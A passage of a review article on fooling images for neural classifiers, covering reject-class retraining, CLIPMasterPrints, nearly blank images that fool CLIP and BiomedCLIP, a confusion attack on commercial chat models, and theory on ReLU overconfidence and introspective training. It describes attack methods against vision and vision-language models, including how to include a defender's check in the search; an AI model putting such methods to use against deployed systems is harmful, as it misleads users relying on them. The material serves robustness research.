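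Ding and colleagues therefore tried three ways of labelling the distorted images on CIFAR-10: keeping the original label, giving each of the ten classes a partner class for its distorted images, and putting all the distorted images in an eleventh "reject" class. With the first two methods, the retrained network classified only about 25% of held-out distorted images correctly, and its accuracy on real photographs dropped sharply. With the reject class, it recognised about 95% of the held-out distorted images.

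The reject class still lowered accuracy on real photographs, from 92.42% to 88.05%, or 437 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The fifteen digit-recognition networks had not lost accuracy, but CPPN patterns are easier to tell from real images than distorted photographs are.

Retraining reduced the share of generated images that fooled the network from between 68.5% and 78.36% to between 27.3% and 58.1%, depending on the stage of the generator's training. Ding and colleagues found that images from different stages hardly overlapped in the network's internal features, so a network that had learned the images of one stage could miss those of a later one. Images from another stage are a harder test than old images from the same stage, but they may be an easier test than a fresh attack, because Ding and colleagues don't report training the generator again on the retrained network. They also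 count an image as fooling the network whenever the network doesn't put it in the reject class, even if the network gives it the label of the original photograph.

The paper presents these figures as evidence that AdvFoolGen outlasts its rivals, which it lists at under 10% after retraining. Whether that is true depends on whether the researchers ran the rival attacks again on the retrained networks. Ding and colleagues describe their tests as "re-attacking" the network, but the numbers suggest otherwise:

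| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Listed in *AdvFoolGen* after retraining | Accuracy on old images (Thakur and colleagues) | Success of the attack after retraining (Thakur and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 9.87% | 90.13% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9.2% | 90.8% | 99% |
| Fixed pattern | 8.91% | 91.09% | 13% |
| Gradient sign | 9.76% | 90.24% | 44.72% |

In every row, the first two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the rates listed for the rivals are almost certainly their error rates on old images. If the comparison had used fresh attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner would have far outperformed AdvFoolGen. The networks facing the rivals had also trained on as many altered images as real ones, 50,000 on CIFAR-10, while the network facing AdvFoolGen had trained on only 5,000. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which attack best survives retraining.

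### An image-text model that trains while the search runs

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, has no fixed list of classes. It converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. The maximum score is 1, but good pairs usually reach only about 0.3 because CLIP places images and captions in separate regions, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

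Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single images that match many captions at once. At each step, the search tries to raise the score of the caption that fits worst. They ran it in three ways: by gradient ascent from noise, by gradient steps from a real photograph with a limit on the change to each pixel, and by evolution. The evolutionary version changes the input of a decoder, a network that turns short codes into pictures, instead of changing pixels directly. For 25 ImageNet classes, the image made by gradient ascent outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes, and the evolved one outscored 97.92%.

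They then tried to remove the weakness by training. CLIP has no classes, so they added a special text token as the reject label. Each batch of ImageNet photographs also included one random noise image and one evolved fooling image, both labelled with that token. After every batch, the search took one evolutionary step from its best previous image to keep up with the model's new weights. With batches of 20, one pass through ImageNet involves more than 60,000 such steps. The original procedure had completed a whole search before each retraining, so this was the closest any of these experiments came to continuous retraining.

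The retrained model scored both the original fooling image and random noise well below the average for real photographs. Freiberger and colleagues then searched from scratch for a new fooling image, which scored about as well as the average real photograph on every targeted caption. They conclude that the retraining works only against existing fooling images.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. An image with an average score would outscore roughly half of the real photographs, whereas the first evolved image had outscored nearly all of them, so retraining may have made the search somewhat harder. They give no percentage that would settle this. The training also used a very low learning rate, and the model saw only one evolved image at a time, each a small change from the one before, so tens of thousands of steps may have covered less variety than a few hundred separate searches.

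Two other defences in the same paper did better on old images, and one of them needs no retraining. Freiberger and colleagues calculated the average position of ImageNet images and of their captions, and moved both groups towards each other by a quarter of the distance between the averages. The old fooling images then outscored only 1.28% to 3.2% of real photographs. They also tested this defence against new images made to fool the shifted model. These outscored 63.2% of real photographs when made by gradient ascent, 44.64% when made from a photograph and 38.64% when evolved. The shift weakened the attack but did not stop it. Because it did this without any training on fooling images, the result is some evidence that the gap between images and captions is part of the cause.

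The other defence is a separate detector, which was trained on 60,000 images, half of them fooling images made from photographs, and classified 99.01% of a test set correctly. Freiberger and colleagues made all the fooling images against CLIP alone and report no search for images that fool both CLIP and the detector. The 99.01% therefore measures accuracy on images that were not made to fool the detector, as did the 98% that Gong and colleagues' detector scored before Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly.

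### Fooling images on current vision-language models

Image-text encoders remain easy to fool. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, ran the single-pixel search on a white canvas, keeping each change that brought the picture closer to a chosen caption. After 50,000 attempts they had changed less than 1% of the colour values. On CLIP, 94.1% of the nearly blank pictures matched their intended ImageNet caption better than any of the 999 others. On DINOv3, an encoder trained without text, 85.8% matched the average image of their intended class better than that of any other class. Of the three sizes of DINOv3 they tested, the smallest was fooled by 96.5% of the pictures and the largest still by 72.5%.

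They also added 1,000 of these pictures to a collection of 1.28 million real photographs. When they searched the collection for each ImageNet class by name, the picture made for that class came first 32.1% of the time. BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder, scored pictures with no visible anatomy as a better match for a radiology report than the patient's own X-ray in 91.2% of cases.

A defender could exploit the fact that the pictures rarely fool a different encoder and often stop working when cropped, blurred or compressed. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP's scores for another kind of fooling image drop markedly when the image is converted to greyscale. But an attacker who knows about such a check can include it in the search. The BiomedCLIP pictures, for instance, contain only grey changes, so converting them to greyscale would not alter them.

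Chat models that accept images are different because they can describe an empty picture as empty. When Gupta, Pandya and colleagues gave one of the nearly blank medical pictures to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, it described the image as black, with no diagnostic content. This was a single illustrative case, and the search had targeted BiomedCLIP, not the chat model.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, ran their search directly on chat models. They altered a screenshot of a web page to make four small open models as uncertain as possible about the next word of their answer. With no limit on the changes, the result looked like noise. They then asked commercial models to describe it. GPT-5.1 described a football match, and GPT-4o described a vending machine in detail. Gemini 3.0 identified the image as static or noise, and Grok 4 refused to answer, flagging the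 image as an attempt to get round its safety rules. When the researchers kept the changes too small to see, every commercial model described the web page correctly.

These were leading models in late 2025, and the evidence is a few examples, not success rates. The search also aimed for uncertainty instead of high confidence in a chosen label. Still, the examples show that some chat models confidently described things that weren't in a noise-like image, even though the search never had access to those models.

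None of these recent experiments retrained the models. No one seems to have published a test in which researchers give a current vision-language chat model a reject label for fooling images, retrain it and attack it again. The 2023 CLIP experiment is still the closest to this.

### The retraining tests side by side

The last column of the table gives the strongest test that each group reports after its defence was in place.

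| Test | Label for the added images | Rounds | Old images | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, ImageNet | Reject class, last layer only | 1 | Good, no separate figure | Median confidence 60.05% to 99.99% in eight of nine cases, 2.60% in the other |
| Grosse and colleagues, MNIST | Reject class | 1 | – | 0.08% or less mislabelled (gradient sign), 16.22% (saliency map) |
| Carlini and Wagner, MNIST | Reject class | 1 | 98.5% detected | 100% succeed |
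| Thakur and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Original label | 1 | 90% to 91% correct | 99% succeed (DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner), 44.72% (gradient sign), 13% (fixed pattern) |
| Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Reject class | 1 | About 95% detected | 27.3% to 58.1% succeed, using other stages of the generator |
| Freiberger and colleagues, CLIP retraining | Special token | Continuous | Scores well below real photographs | Scores like an average real photograph |
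| Freiberger and colleagues, CLIP shift | None, no retraining | – | Outscore 1.28% to 3.2% of photographs | Outscore 38.64% to 63.2% of photographs |
| Freiberger and colleagues, detector | Separate network | 1 | 99.01% correct | Not reported |

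## Theory: why a retrained classifier still has fooling images

In most tests so far, retrained classifiers rejected old fooling images, but new attacks still fooled them. Researchers' explanations range from an informal hypothesis to a fully proven theorem, but the theorem concerns inputs with unlimited pixel values, which no image file can hold. For ordinary images, the support comes from experiments and from the argument that any training set can cover only a small part of the space of possible images.

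### Classifiers without a measure of how likely an image is

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to how discriminative models learn p(y|x), the probability of each label y for a given image x. Training places the borders between classes around the training images, but those borders extend through the rest of the space, so every possible image falls into some class's region. In a high-dimensional space, that region can be far larger than the part its training images occupy. A search can therefore find images that are far from both the border and the real images but that the classifier still labels with high confidence.

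One of their smaller experiments fits this account. When they erased some copies of a repeated motif from CPPN pictures, the classifier's confidence fell slightly in many cases, so the extra copies had been adding to it. A photograph with many pairs of fox ears would be very odd, but a classifier has no output that measures how odd the whole picture is, and it can treat each pair as further evidence of a fox.

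A generative model learns the joint probability p(x, y). Summing this over all labels gives p(x), the probability of the image itself. A system could then discount any label when p(x) is low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this on photographs because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tried it on digits. They trained ten generative models, one per digit, and gave each new picture the label of the model under which it was most likely. Their formula for confidence adds a constant, η, to every term of the softmax:

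p(y|x) = [exp(α·ℓ_y) + η] / Σ_c [exp(α·ℓ_c) + η]

Here ℓ_y is the estimated log-likelihood of the picture under the model for digit y, α is a scaling factor, and the sum runs over all ten digits. Suppose the exponential is 10⁻⁹ for the best digit and 10⁻¹² for each of the others, so that the picture is very unlikely under every model. Without η, the best digit still gets 99.1%, but with η = 0.001 all ten get almost exactly 10%.

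Schott and colleagues then ran gradient ascent from random noise, aiming for 90% confidence. This produced unrecognisable images that fooled an ordinary network and one trained on adversarial examples, but none that the generative classifier labelled with high confidence. Adding η to ordinary networks didn't help, which suggests that the learned likelihoods made the difference. However, Schott and colleagues acknowledge that their model's structure makes it impossible to compute gradients, which may give it an unfair advantage against attacks. The model matched ordinary networks on MNIST, with 99.0% accuracy, but a preliminary version reached only 54% on CIFAR-10.

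p(x) has turned out to be an unreliable guide for photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that can calculate an image's exact likelihood, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits the model uses to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 photographs left out of training averaged 3.46 bits. Pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39, and images of a single constant colour averaged only 0.59. Since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

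The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that house-number pictures have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they sit in the middle of the region the model has learned. In line with this, they could raise the likelihood of any set of images by making them greyer. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes the failure as most common when the unfamiliar images are "simpler" than the training set.

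This is a problem for screening out fooling images by their low p(x). The single-pixel search of Gupta and colleagues changes less than 4% of a black canvas, so its images are close to the constant images to which Glow assigned the highest likelihood. A cut-off on p(x) might reject static but accept these images, although neither group tested this.

However, a high likelihood isn't necessarily a typical one. A normal distribution in 784 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, is densest at its centre, yet nearly every sample lies about 28 units away. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore tested whether inputs had likelihoods similar to those of real data, rather than just high ones. This identified the unfamiliar images in several cases where the simpler test had failed. They didn't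 test it against a search for fooling images, which could presumably aim for both a typical likelihood and high confidence.

Some generative models are also easy to attack directly. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a classifier built on a generative model and got a 97.5% error rate, although those were adversarial examples, not fooling images. An ordinary classifier doesn't estimate p(x), but it is still a conjecture that this causes fooling images and that a good estimate would prevent them, with one encouraging result on digits.

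### Why confidence grows far from the data

Dividing up the space explains why unrecognisable pictures get labels, but not why they get such high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the high confidence to linearity. A linear score changes by the same amount with each step in a given direction, so it reaches its extremes far from the training data. The effect grows with the number of pixels. If each of n pixels moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε·m·n. For a 784-pixel digit with ε and m both 0.1, the rise is 7.84, enough to take the confidence in one of two classes from 50% to 99.96%.

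The simplest classifier Goodfellow and colleagues tested has only one linear layer, and it still gave some digit more than 50% confidence on 59.8% of noise images, so depth is not the cause. Deep networks also behave much like linear ones over long stretches of input space. When Goodfellow and colleagues steadily changed the pixels of a picture of a 4 along one fixed direction, the network's scores for the ten digits followed straight lines with a few bends.

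Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned this observation into a theorem. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise returns zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and in region l the scores are

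f(x) = V_l·x + a_l

where the matrix V_l has one row per class and a_l holds the constants. Suppose that no V_l has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a scale factor α > 0 and a class k such that the network gives k a confidence of at least 1 − ε on the input αx. As α goes to infinity, that confidence goes to 1.

The proof follows the input outwards along a straight line from the origin:

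1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the line stays in a single region for good.
2. In that last region, the score of class k at αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of the matrix. Each score is a straight line in α, with slope v_k·x.
3. Two slopes can be equal only if x is at right angles to the difference between the two rows. When the rows differ, almost no x meets that condition, so one class nearly always has the steepest slope.
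4. The lead of that class over each of the others grows without limit. Its confidence is 1 divided by 1 + Σ exp(−lead), which approaches 1.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and the usual kinds of pooling. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on identical rows very weak, since it fails only if two classes respond to every pixel in exactly the same way throughout a region. Dividing all scores by a constant doesn't help, because the leads still grow. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence is high on these inputs.

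The LeNet in the fifteen-round experiment used ReLUs, so the theorem applies to each of its retrained versions, whatever images went into the reject class. But the class with the highest score far from the data may be the reject class. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that retraining should aim for this outcome, though they can't guarantee it.

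Vernekar and colleagues trained two networks on two clusters of points on a plane, centred on (−10, 0) and (10, 0). One learned to put points just outside the clusters in a reject class, and the other learned to give those points equal confidence in both real classes. The researchers tested both networks on points from a much larger square, running from −50 to 50 on each axis. The network with the reject class rejected the distant points, while the other gave many of them high confidence. This is encouraging for the reject class, but the extra training points surrounded the clusters on every side, which is easy to arrange on a plane, and the researchers did not search for points that the network would wrongly accept.

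The theorem applies to one family of networks. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the training examples, every bump is close to zero, so every class gets nearly equal confidence. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test, such a network made no errors on the noise images, but its average confidence on real digits was only 60.6%, and deeper versions proved hard to train. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) showed how to guarantee low confidence far from the data while keeping a ReLU network.

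Networks that the theorem doesn't cover can also have fooling images. Vision transformers contain operations that aren't piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but Gupta and colleagues easily fooled one.

### Real images have limited pixel values

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. An image file can't hold a pixel brighter than white, so if black is 0 and white is 1, every valid picture lies inside a box with sides of length 1. Multiplying a picture by a large α takes it out of the box.

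They tested how much of the effect remains when pixel values stay within the valid range. They multiplied random noise images by an increasing factor α until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then lowered every value above 1 to 1, which made the images valid again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still got more than 95% confidence. The clipped images no longer look much like the original noise. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values become 1, so the image is mostly white with darker specks.

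Hein and colleagues ran the same test on an MNIST network trained to give low confidence on noise. The median factor was 3 × 10¹⁵, and the network gave none of the valid pictures more than 95% confidence. The theorem holds for both MNIST networks, although this method almost always fools one and never fools the other. The theorem therefore can't show whether a particular retrained classifier has any valid fooling images, so the evidence for those has to come from attacks.

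### How little a reject class can cover

An MNIST-sized picture has 784 pixels with 256 possible grey levels each, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1,888, possible pictures. The last of the fifteen digit networks had 19,000 fooling images in its reject class, about one in every 10^1,884 possible pictures. A larger collection would still be a tiny fraction of the total. Even if each reject image made the network reject every picture within 64 grey levels of it at every pixel (a quarter of the full range in either direction), covering the whole space would take at least 10^233 reject images.

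Retraining could still work despite these numbers. MNIST's 60,000 training digits are also a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, yet LeNet classifies about 99% of new digits correctly because it learns features they share with the training digits. A reject class has to work the same way, through general rules such as "reject anything with the smooth, regular texture of a CPPN drawing". The network retrained on photographs seems to have learned such a rule.

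Generalising to new fooling images is harder than generalising to new digits because of where the examples come from. Let r be the share of fooling images in the training data, q(x) the probability that the process that collected them would produce picture x, and p(x) the probability of x among real images. By Bayes' rule, the correct reject probability is

r·q(x) / [r·q(x) + (1 − r)·p(x)]

For a familiar kind of CPPN pattern, q(x) is much larger than p(x), and the answer is close to 1. When the reject class contains only CPPN pictures, q(x) and p(x) are both practically zero for static, so the training data contain almost no information about their ratio. The network's answer then depends on how its learned features happen to extend to static.

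A fresh attack can also succeed with pictures of the same kind as before. New test digits are random draws, so a rule that works 99.9% of the time makes about one mistake in a thousand, but an attack searches for the mistakes. If a network rejects 99.9% of all CPPN pictures, about a thousand in every million get through, and the search keeps any it finds and builds on them. A retrained network could therefore reject nearly all the old fooling images and still be fooled by a fresh attack.

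Searches also tend to find points in the same regions, so they sample the space poorly. Vernekar and colleagues trained a generator to produce reject examples around their two clusters. Even in two dimensions and after much adjustment, its points covered only part of the border and were too similar to improve the classifier much. Both of their training methods worked when they instead spread reject examples evenly over the whole square, but covering the space this way is impractical in 784 dimensions.

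The frequency of fooling images matters as much as the number of possible pictures. Gupta and colleagues ran their single-pixel search on a LeNet trained on MNIST and reached a median confidence of 99.68% within 500 queries per digit, after changing about a fifth of the pixels. On ImageNet, the vision transformer's median confidence reached 95% after 13,700 queries per class. A search that tries so few of the possible pictures can succeed only if there are many routes to high confidence. However, these classifiers had no reject class, and we can't estimate how many of those routes retraining closes by counting possible pictures.

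### A worked example with two features

A simple example shows how a reject class can catch the fooling images it was trained on but miss others. Suppose a classifier reduces every picture to two numbers, u and v. Real pictures of class A lie near (5, 0) and those of class B near (−5, 0), and v measures some pattern that real pictures don't have. Class A's score is u and class B's is −u. Without a reject class, v has no effect, so pictures at (5, 5) and (5, −5) get the same 99.995% confidence for A as a real picture at (5, 0).

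Suppose we now add a reject class with one training example at (0, 5), and training gives it a score of 1.5v. At (0, 5) the three scores are 0, 0 and 7.5. Their exponentials are 1, 1 and 1,808, so the reject class gets 99.9% of the probability. It also gets 92.4% at (5, 5), which was not in the training data, so the defence has generalised. But at (5, −5) the scores are 5, −5 and −7.5, and class A gets 99.995%, so a new search can still find fooling inputs by moving in the negative v direction.

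The next round adds (5, −5) to the reject class. Suppose the new reject score is au + bv. It must exceed the scores of 0 at (0, 5), so b must be positive. It must also exceed A's score of 5 at (5, −5), so 5a − 5b must be more than 5, which means a must be more than 1 + b. The reject score at (5, 0) is then 5a, which is more than 5, so the classifier rejects real pictures of class A. If b stays at 1.5, a has to be more than 2.5, and A's confidence on its own pictures falls below 0.06%.

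Adding a constant to a linear score helps slightly. With the score 4 − 0.7v, the classifier puts both reject examples and both kinds of real picture in the right class, but only narrowly, and it again assigns (5, 5) to class A, with 98.9% confidence. No linear score can reject both (5, 5) and (5, −5) while accepting (5, 0), because (5, 0) lies halfway between them. The reject class's lead over A is a linear function, so its value at (5, 0) is the average of its values at the other two points. If the lead is positive at both of those points, it is also positive at (5, 0), and the classifier rejects that picture too.

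A more flexible reject score can do better. Here abs(v) is the absolute value of v, which two ReLUs can compute as max(0, v) + max(0, −v). The table gives the winning class and its confidence for four reject scores.

| Reject score | (5, 0), real A | (0, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, −5) | (10, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5v | A, 99.3% | Reject, 99.9% | Reject, 92.4% | A, 99.995% | A, over 99.99% |
| 4 − 0.7v | A, 73.1% | Reject, 45.2% | A, 98.9% | Reject, 92.4% | A, 92.4% |
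| 1.5·abs(v) | A, 99.3% | Reject, 99.9% | Reject, 92.4% | Reject, 92.4% | A, 92.4% |
| 2·abs(u) + 3·abs(v) − 12 | A, 99.9% | Reject, 90.9% | Reject, 99.97% | Reject, 99.97% | Reject, over 99.99% |

The reject score 1.5·abs(v) classifies every training example correctly, but at (10, −5) it is only 7.5, while A's score is 10. A's lead grows further out in the same direction, as the theorem predicts. At (40, −20), the lead is 10 and A's confidence is 99.995%. The last score grows faster than A's and B's in every direction, so the reject class always wins far from the data. The theorem holds here too, but the confidence that approaches 1 is in the reject class. A and B can win only inside a diamond around the origin, where abs(u) + 3·abs(v) is less than 12.

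The last two scores both classify every training example correctly, so the training data doesn't determine which one the network learns. Testing on old fooling images at (0, 5) and (5, −5) wouldn't distinguish them either, but a new attack would.

Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so their case resembles the linear one. If the internal features of two fooling images average out to those of a real photograph in the class they imitate, no last-layer weights can reject both and still accept the photograph. This should happen much less often with hundreds or thousands of features than with two, so it may not be why their defence failed. Goodfellow and colleagues report a related difficulty. A last layer alone can't represent every function of the features it receives, and they got poor results when they trained a network to resist changes to those features.

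### Could the loop end?

Nothing proved so far rules out that, after some round of retraining, every search for fooling images will fail. There are finitely many valid pictures, so the loop would have to stop eventually if each retrained network rejected every fooling image found up to then. But there are 10^1,888 pictures, so that guarantee has no practical value. More usefully, a resistant network exists. Goodfellow and colleagues point to the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes. One such function accepts pictures that look like digits and rejects all others. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that network, or that its size would be practical.

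The proofs show that ordinary ReLU networks become overconfident somewhere in unlimited space, and that a linear reject score can't enclose a class from both sides. They don't settle whether a search can still find valid fooling images after a deep network has been retrained on its own. That has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may depend on the network, the data and how the training images are chosen. Fifteen rounds with one small network are evidence that the loop can go on for a long time, but they don't show that it always will.

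## Experiments in which training on generated images did reduce fooling

Training on images found by search has made some classifiers much harder to fool. In some experiments, a new search found only images to which the retrained classifier assigned low confidence. In others, the new images still received high confidence, but they looked like their assigned class and so were not fooling images. Most of these researchers ran far more searches than Nguyen and colleagues did and used training targets other than a reject class.

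### Introspective networks

An introspective network is a classifier that learns from pictures made by searching against itself. Lazarow, Jin and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Generative Modeling*, developed the method from work that Tu had published in 2007. They wanted to generate pictures, not defend a classifier, but the procedure closely resembles the reject-class loop:

1. Collect real images, and make a set of false ones from random noise.
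2. Train a network to tell the real images from the false ones.
3. Change the false images by gradient ascent until the network accepts them as real.
4. Add the results to the false images, continue training the network, and return to step 3.

The experiments on textures such as tree bark or bricks ran for 70 rounds, each adding 200 generated images. Every search started from the previous round's images. The images began as static, developed a rough outline of the texture, and ended up looking much like the original. With other training sets, the same procedure produced faces and house numbers.

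The complete generator keeps the network from every round, 60 to 200 in total, and adjusts a new noise image to each in turn. A version with a single network produced worse pictures. So the best pictures don't show what a search starting from noise would find using only the last network.

In the companion paper *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017) tested whether the false images also improve ordinary classification. Their softmax version has no reject class. A false image made to imitate class k adds ln(1 + exp(z_k)) to the training error, where z_k is the score of class k. This term is close to zero only when z_k is well below zero, so training on a false 3 lowers the score for 3 and leaves the other scores alone. They added 200 false images at a time and reduced the learning rate at round 25, so the loop ran for at least 25 rounds.

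The gains in accuracy were small. With a separate yes-or-no network for each digit, the error on MNIST fell from 0.87% to 0.78%. Using plain noise as the false images gave 0.89%, so the search helped. With one softmax network for all ten digits, the error fell from 0.77% to 0.72%, but label smoothing, a standard technique that discourages extreme confidence, reached 0.69%. On CIFAR-10, without the usual cropped and mirrored copies of the photographs, the error fell from 12.38% to 11.46%, and plain noise gave about half of that improvement. Jin and colleagues warn that later false images may harm accuracy because they become so similar to real ones.

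When applied to each network directly, the fast gradient sign method produced 5,111 altered digits that fooled the ordinary network and about half as many, 2,679, that fooled the introspective one. However, 3,134 of the digits made against the ordinary network also fooled the introspective one. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should normally fool it more often than one borrowed from another network. Here the borrowed attack did better, which suggests that the method's single gradient step was a poor way to find the introspective network's weaknesses, and that an attack with many steps would have fooled it more often.

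### Why accepted images come to look like the data

Let q(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to picture x being real. If there are equally many real and false images and the classifier is exactly right, Bayes' rule gives

p⁺(x) = [q(x) / (1 − q(x))] · p⁻(x)

where p⁺(x) is the probability of x among real images and p⁻(x) its probability among false ones. If q(x) is 0.9, the picture is nine times as common among the real images. In the version with a series of networks, each search aims to produce pictures in proportion to the right-hand side, and these become the next false images.

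As an example of a classifier that is not exactly right, suppose there are only three kinds of picture and the first network has learned only to separate static from everything else.

| Kind of picture | Real images | False images at the start | After the first search | After the second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98% | 1% | 9.9% | 98% |
| Stripes | 1% | 9% | 89.1% | 1% |
| Static | 1% | 90% | 1% | 1% |

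Pictures other than static make up 99% of the real images and 10% of the false ones, so the first search multiplies their share by 9.9. Most of the false images are now stripes, which fool the first network. The second network learns to separate all three kinds, and the search using it reproduces the real proportions. The false images are then indistinguishable from the real ones, so the best possible answer is 50% for every picture and further rounds change nothing.

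According to Tu's theorem, as Lazarow and colleagues state it, the KL divergence from the real images to the false ones never increases from one round to the next. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and in the example it falls from 4.43 to 2.20 and then to 0. The proof assumes that each new classifier improves on the last and that the search draws pictures in exactly the right proportions. In practice, the search for textures stops soon after the network accepts a picture, so it only approximates those proportions.

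A search for images that an introspective network accepts should therefore succeed however well the training has gone. If the training loop has worked, the images it finds will look like the data, and continuing to train the network to reject them would be a mistake.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2017) made the most informative comparison, in *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks*. They trained two networks of the same design to recognise real photographs of faces. One, the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, learned to reject pictures made by a second network. The other, an introspective network, learned to reject pictures made by gradient ascent on its own score. When the researchers ran gradient ascent against both, the pictures that the introspective network accepted looked like faces, but those that the discriminator accepted didn't.

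Both networks were trained on a steady supply of new false images, so new images alone can't explain the difference. The false images also have to come from the kind of search that someone will later run. However, the evidence consists of sample pictures from one pair of networks, and the search stopped once a picture scored within the range of real photographs. Lee and colleagues don't report what the search would have found if it had continued to the highest possible score.

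### Lowering confidence around noise images

Hein and colleagues, whose theorem predicts high confidence far from the training data, also proposed a way to reduce it on valid images. In adversarial confidence-enhancing training, half of every batch consists of blurred noise images. For each of them, 40 steps of gradient ascent look for the most confident picture nearby, and training then lowers the network's confidence in that picture. The error to minimise is

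error on real images + λ · average over noise images z of [ maximum over u near z of log c(u) ]

where c(u) is the network's highest confidence in any class for picture u, and λ is 1. "Near" means that no pixel differs from z by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part is smallest when every class gets equal confidence, which is 10% for ten classes.

They compared this with training on the same type of noise without the search. The table gives the average highest confidence under a new attack of 200 steps, compared with 40 in training. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

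| Training data | Ordinary network | Trained on noise, no search | Trained on noise with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| House numbers | 100% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

Both kinds of noise training gave the lowest possible confidence on ordinary noise, but for three of the four data sets, only training with a search also withstood the attack. The two methods used the same noise and nearly the same target, so this is good evidence that searching again at every step matters. Training with a search caused almost no loss of accuracy. Compared with the ordinary network, the error fell from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST.

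The MNIST row is consistent with the fifteen rounds that failed on digits. In that row, training on noise without any search was already enough, which suggests that images close to blurred noise are an easy case. A CPPN search can move much further from noise and draw smooth strokes.

The protection weakens outside the region covered in training. The MNIST network's average confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 82.1% to 75.2%, and the CIFAR-10 network was no less confident about CIFAR-100 photographs than before. Some artificial fooling images also still worked. Multiplied and clipped noise, which almost always fools ordinary networks, got more than 95% confidence from the house-number network 50.2% of the time, even though such images are almost entirely white. The rate was 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network and zero for the CIFAR-100 network.

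### When maximising a score produces a recognisable picture

Adversarial training applies a similar search to real photographs. Each training step searches for the small change to each photograph that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered photograph with its correct label. Thakur and colleagues also kept the correct labels, but they made their altered images in advance, whereas adversarial training always runs the search against the current weights.

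Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet, then ran gradient ascent on its class scores. The change to each training image had a Euclidean length of at most 3, which is about two levels out of 255 if spread evenly over all colour values. Gradient ascent could change an image by more than ten times as much, yet it produced recognisable animals and objects. On the ordinary AlexNet, gradient ascent had mostly produced unrecognisable images.

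This is probably because an ordinary network can rely on faint patterns that people don't notice, and a search can easily add those patterns. Adversarial training penalises a network whenever a faint change alters its answer. The search then has to add larger features, such as fur or a beak, to raise a class score substantially. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), an adversarially trained classifier steered an image generator to better pictures than an ordinary classifier did, which also supports this explanation.

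Santurkar and colleagues helped the search by starting from blurred random images that matched the average colours and layout of the chosen class. They also turned photographs and simple sketches into pictures of other classes, so the class-matched starting images can't fully explain the results, but they don't report a broad search from arbitrary noise. The network was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. Another network, trained to separate horses from zebras, seems to have associated horses with blue sky, and the search changed the pictures accordingly.

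Their numerical measures are also hard to interpret. The generated ImageNet pictures had an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score is high when a separate classifier confidently labels a varied set of pictures, but Santurkar and colleagues note that pictures made by attacking one classifier often fool others too. Their pictures did worse than BigGAN's on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better.

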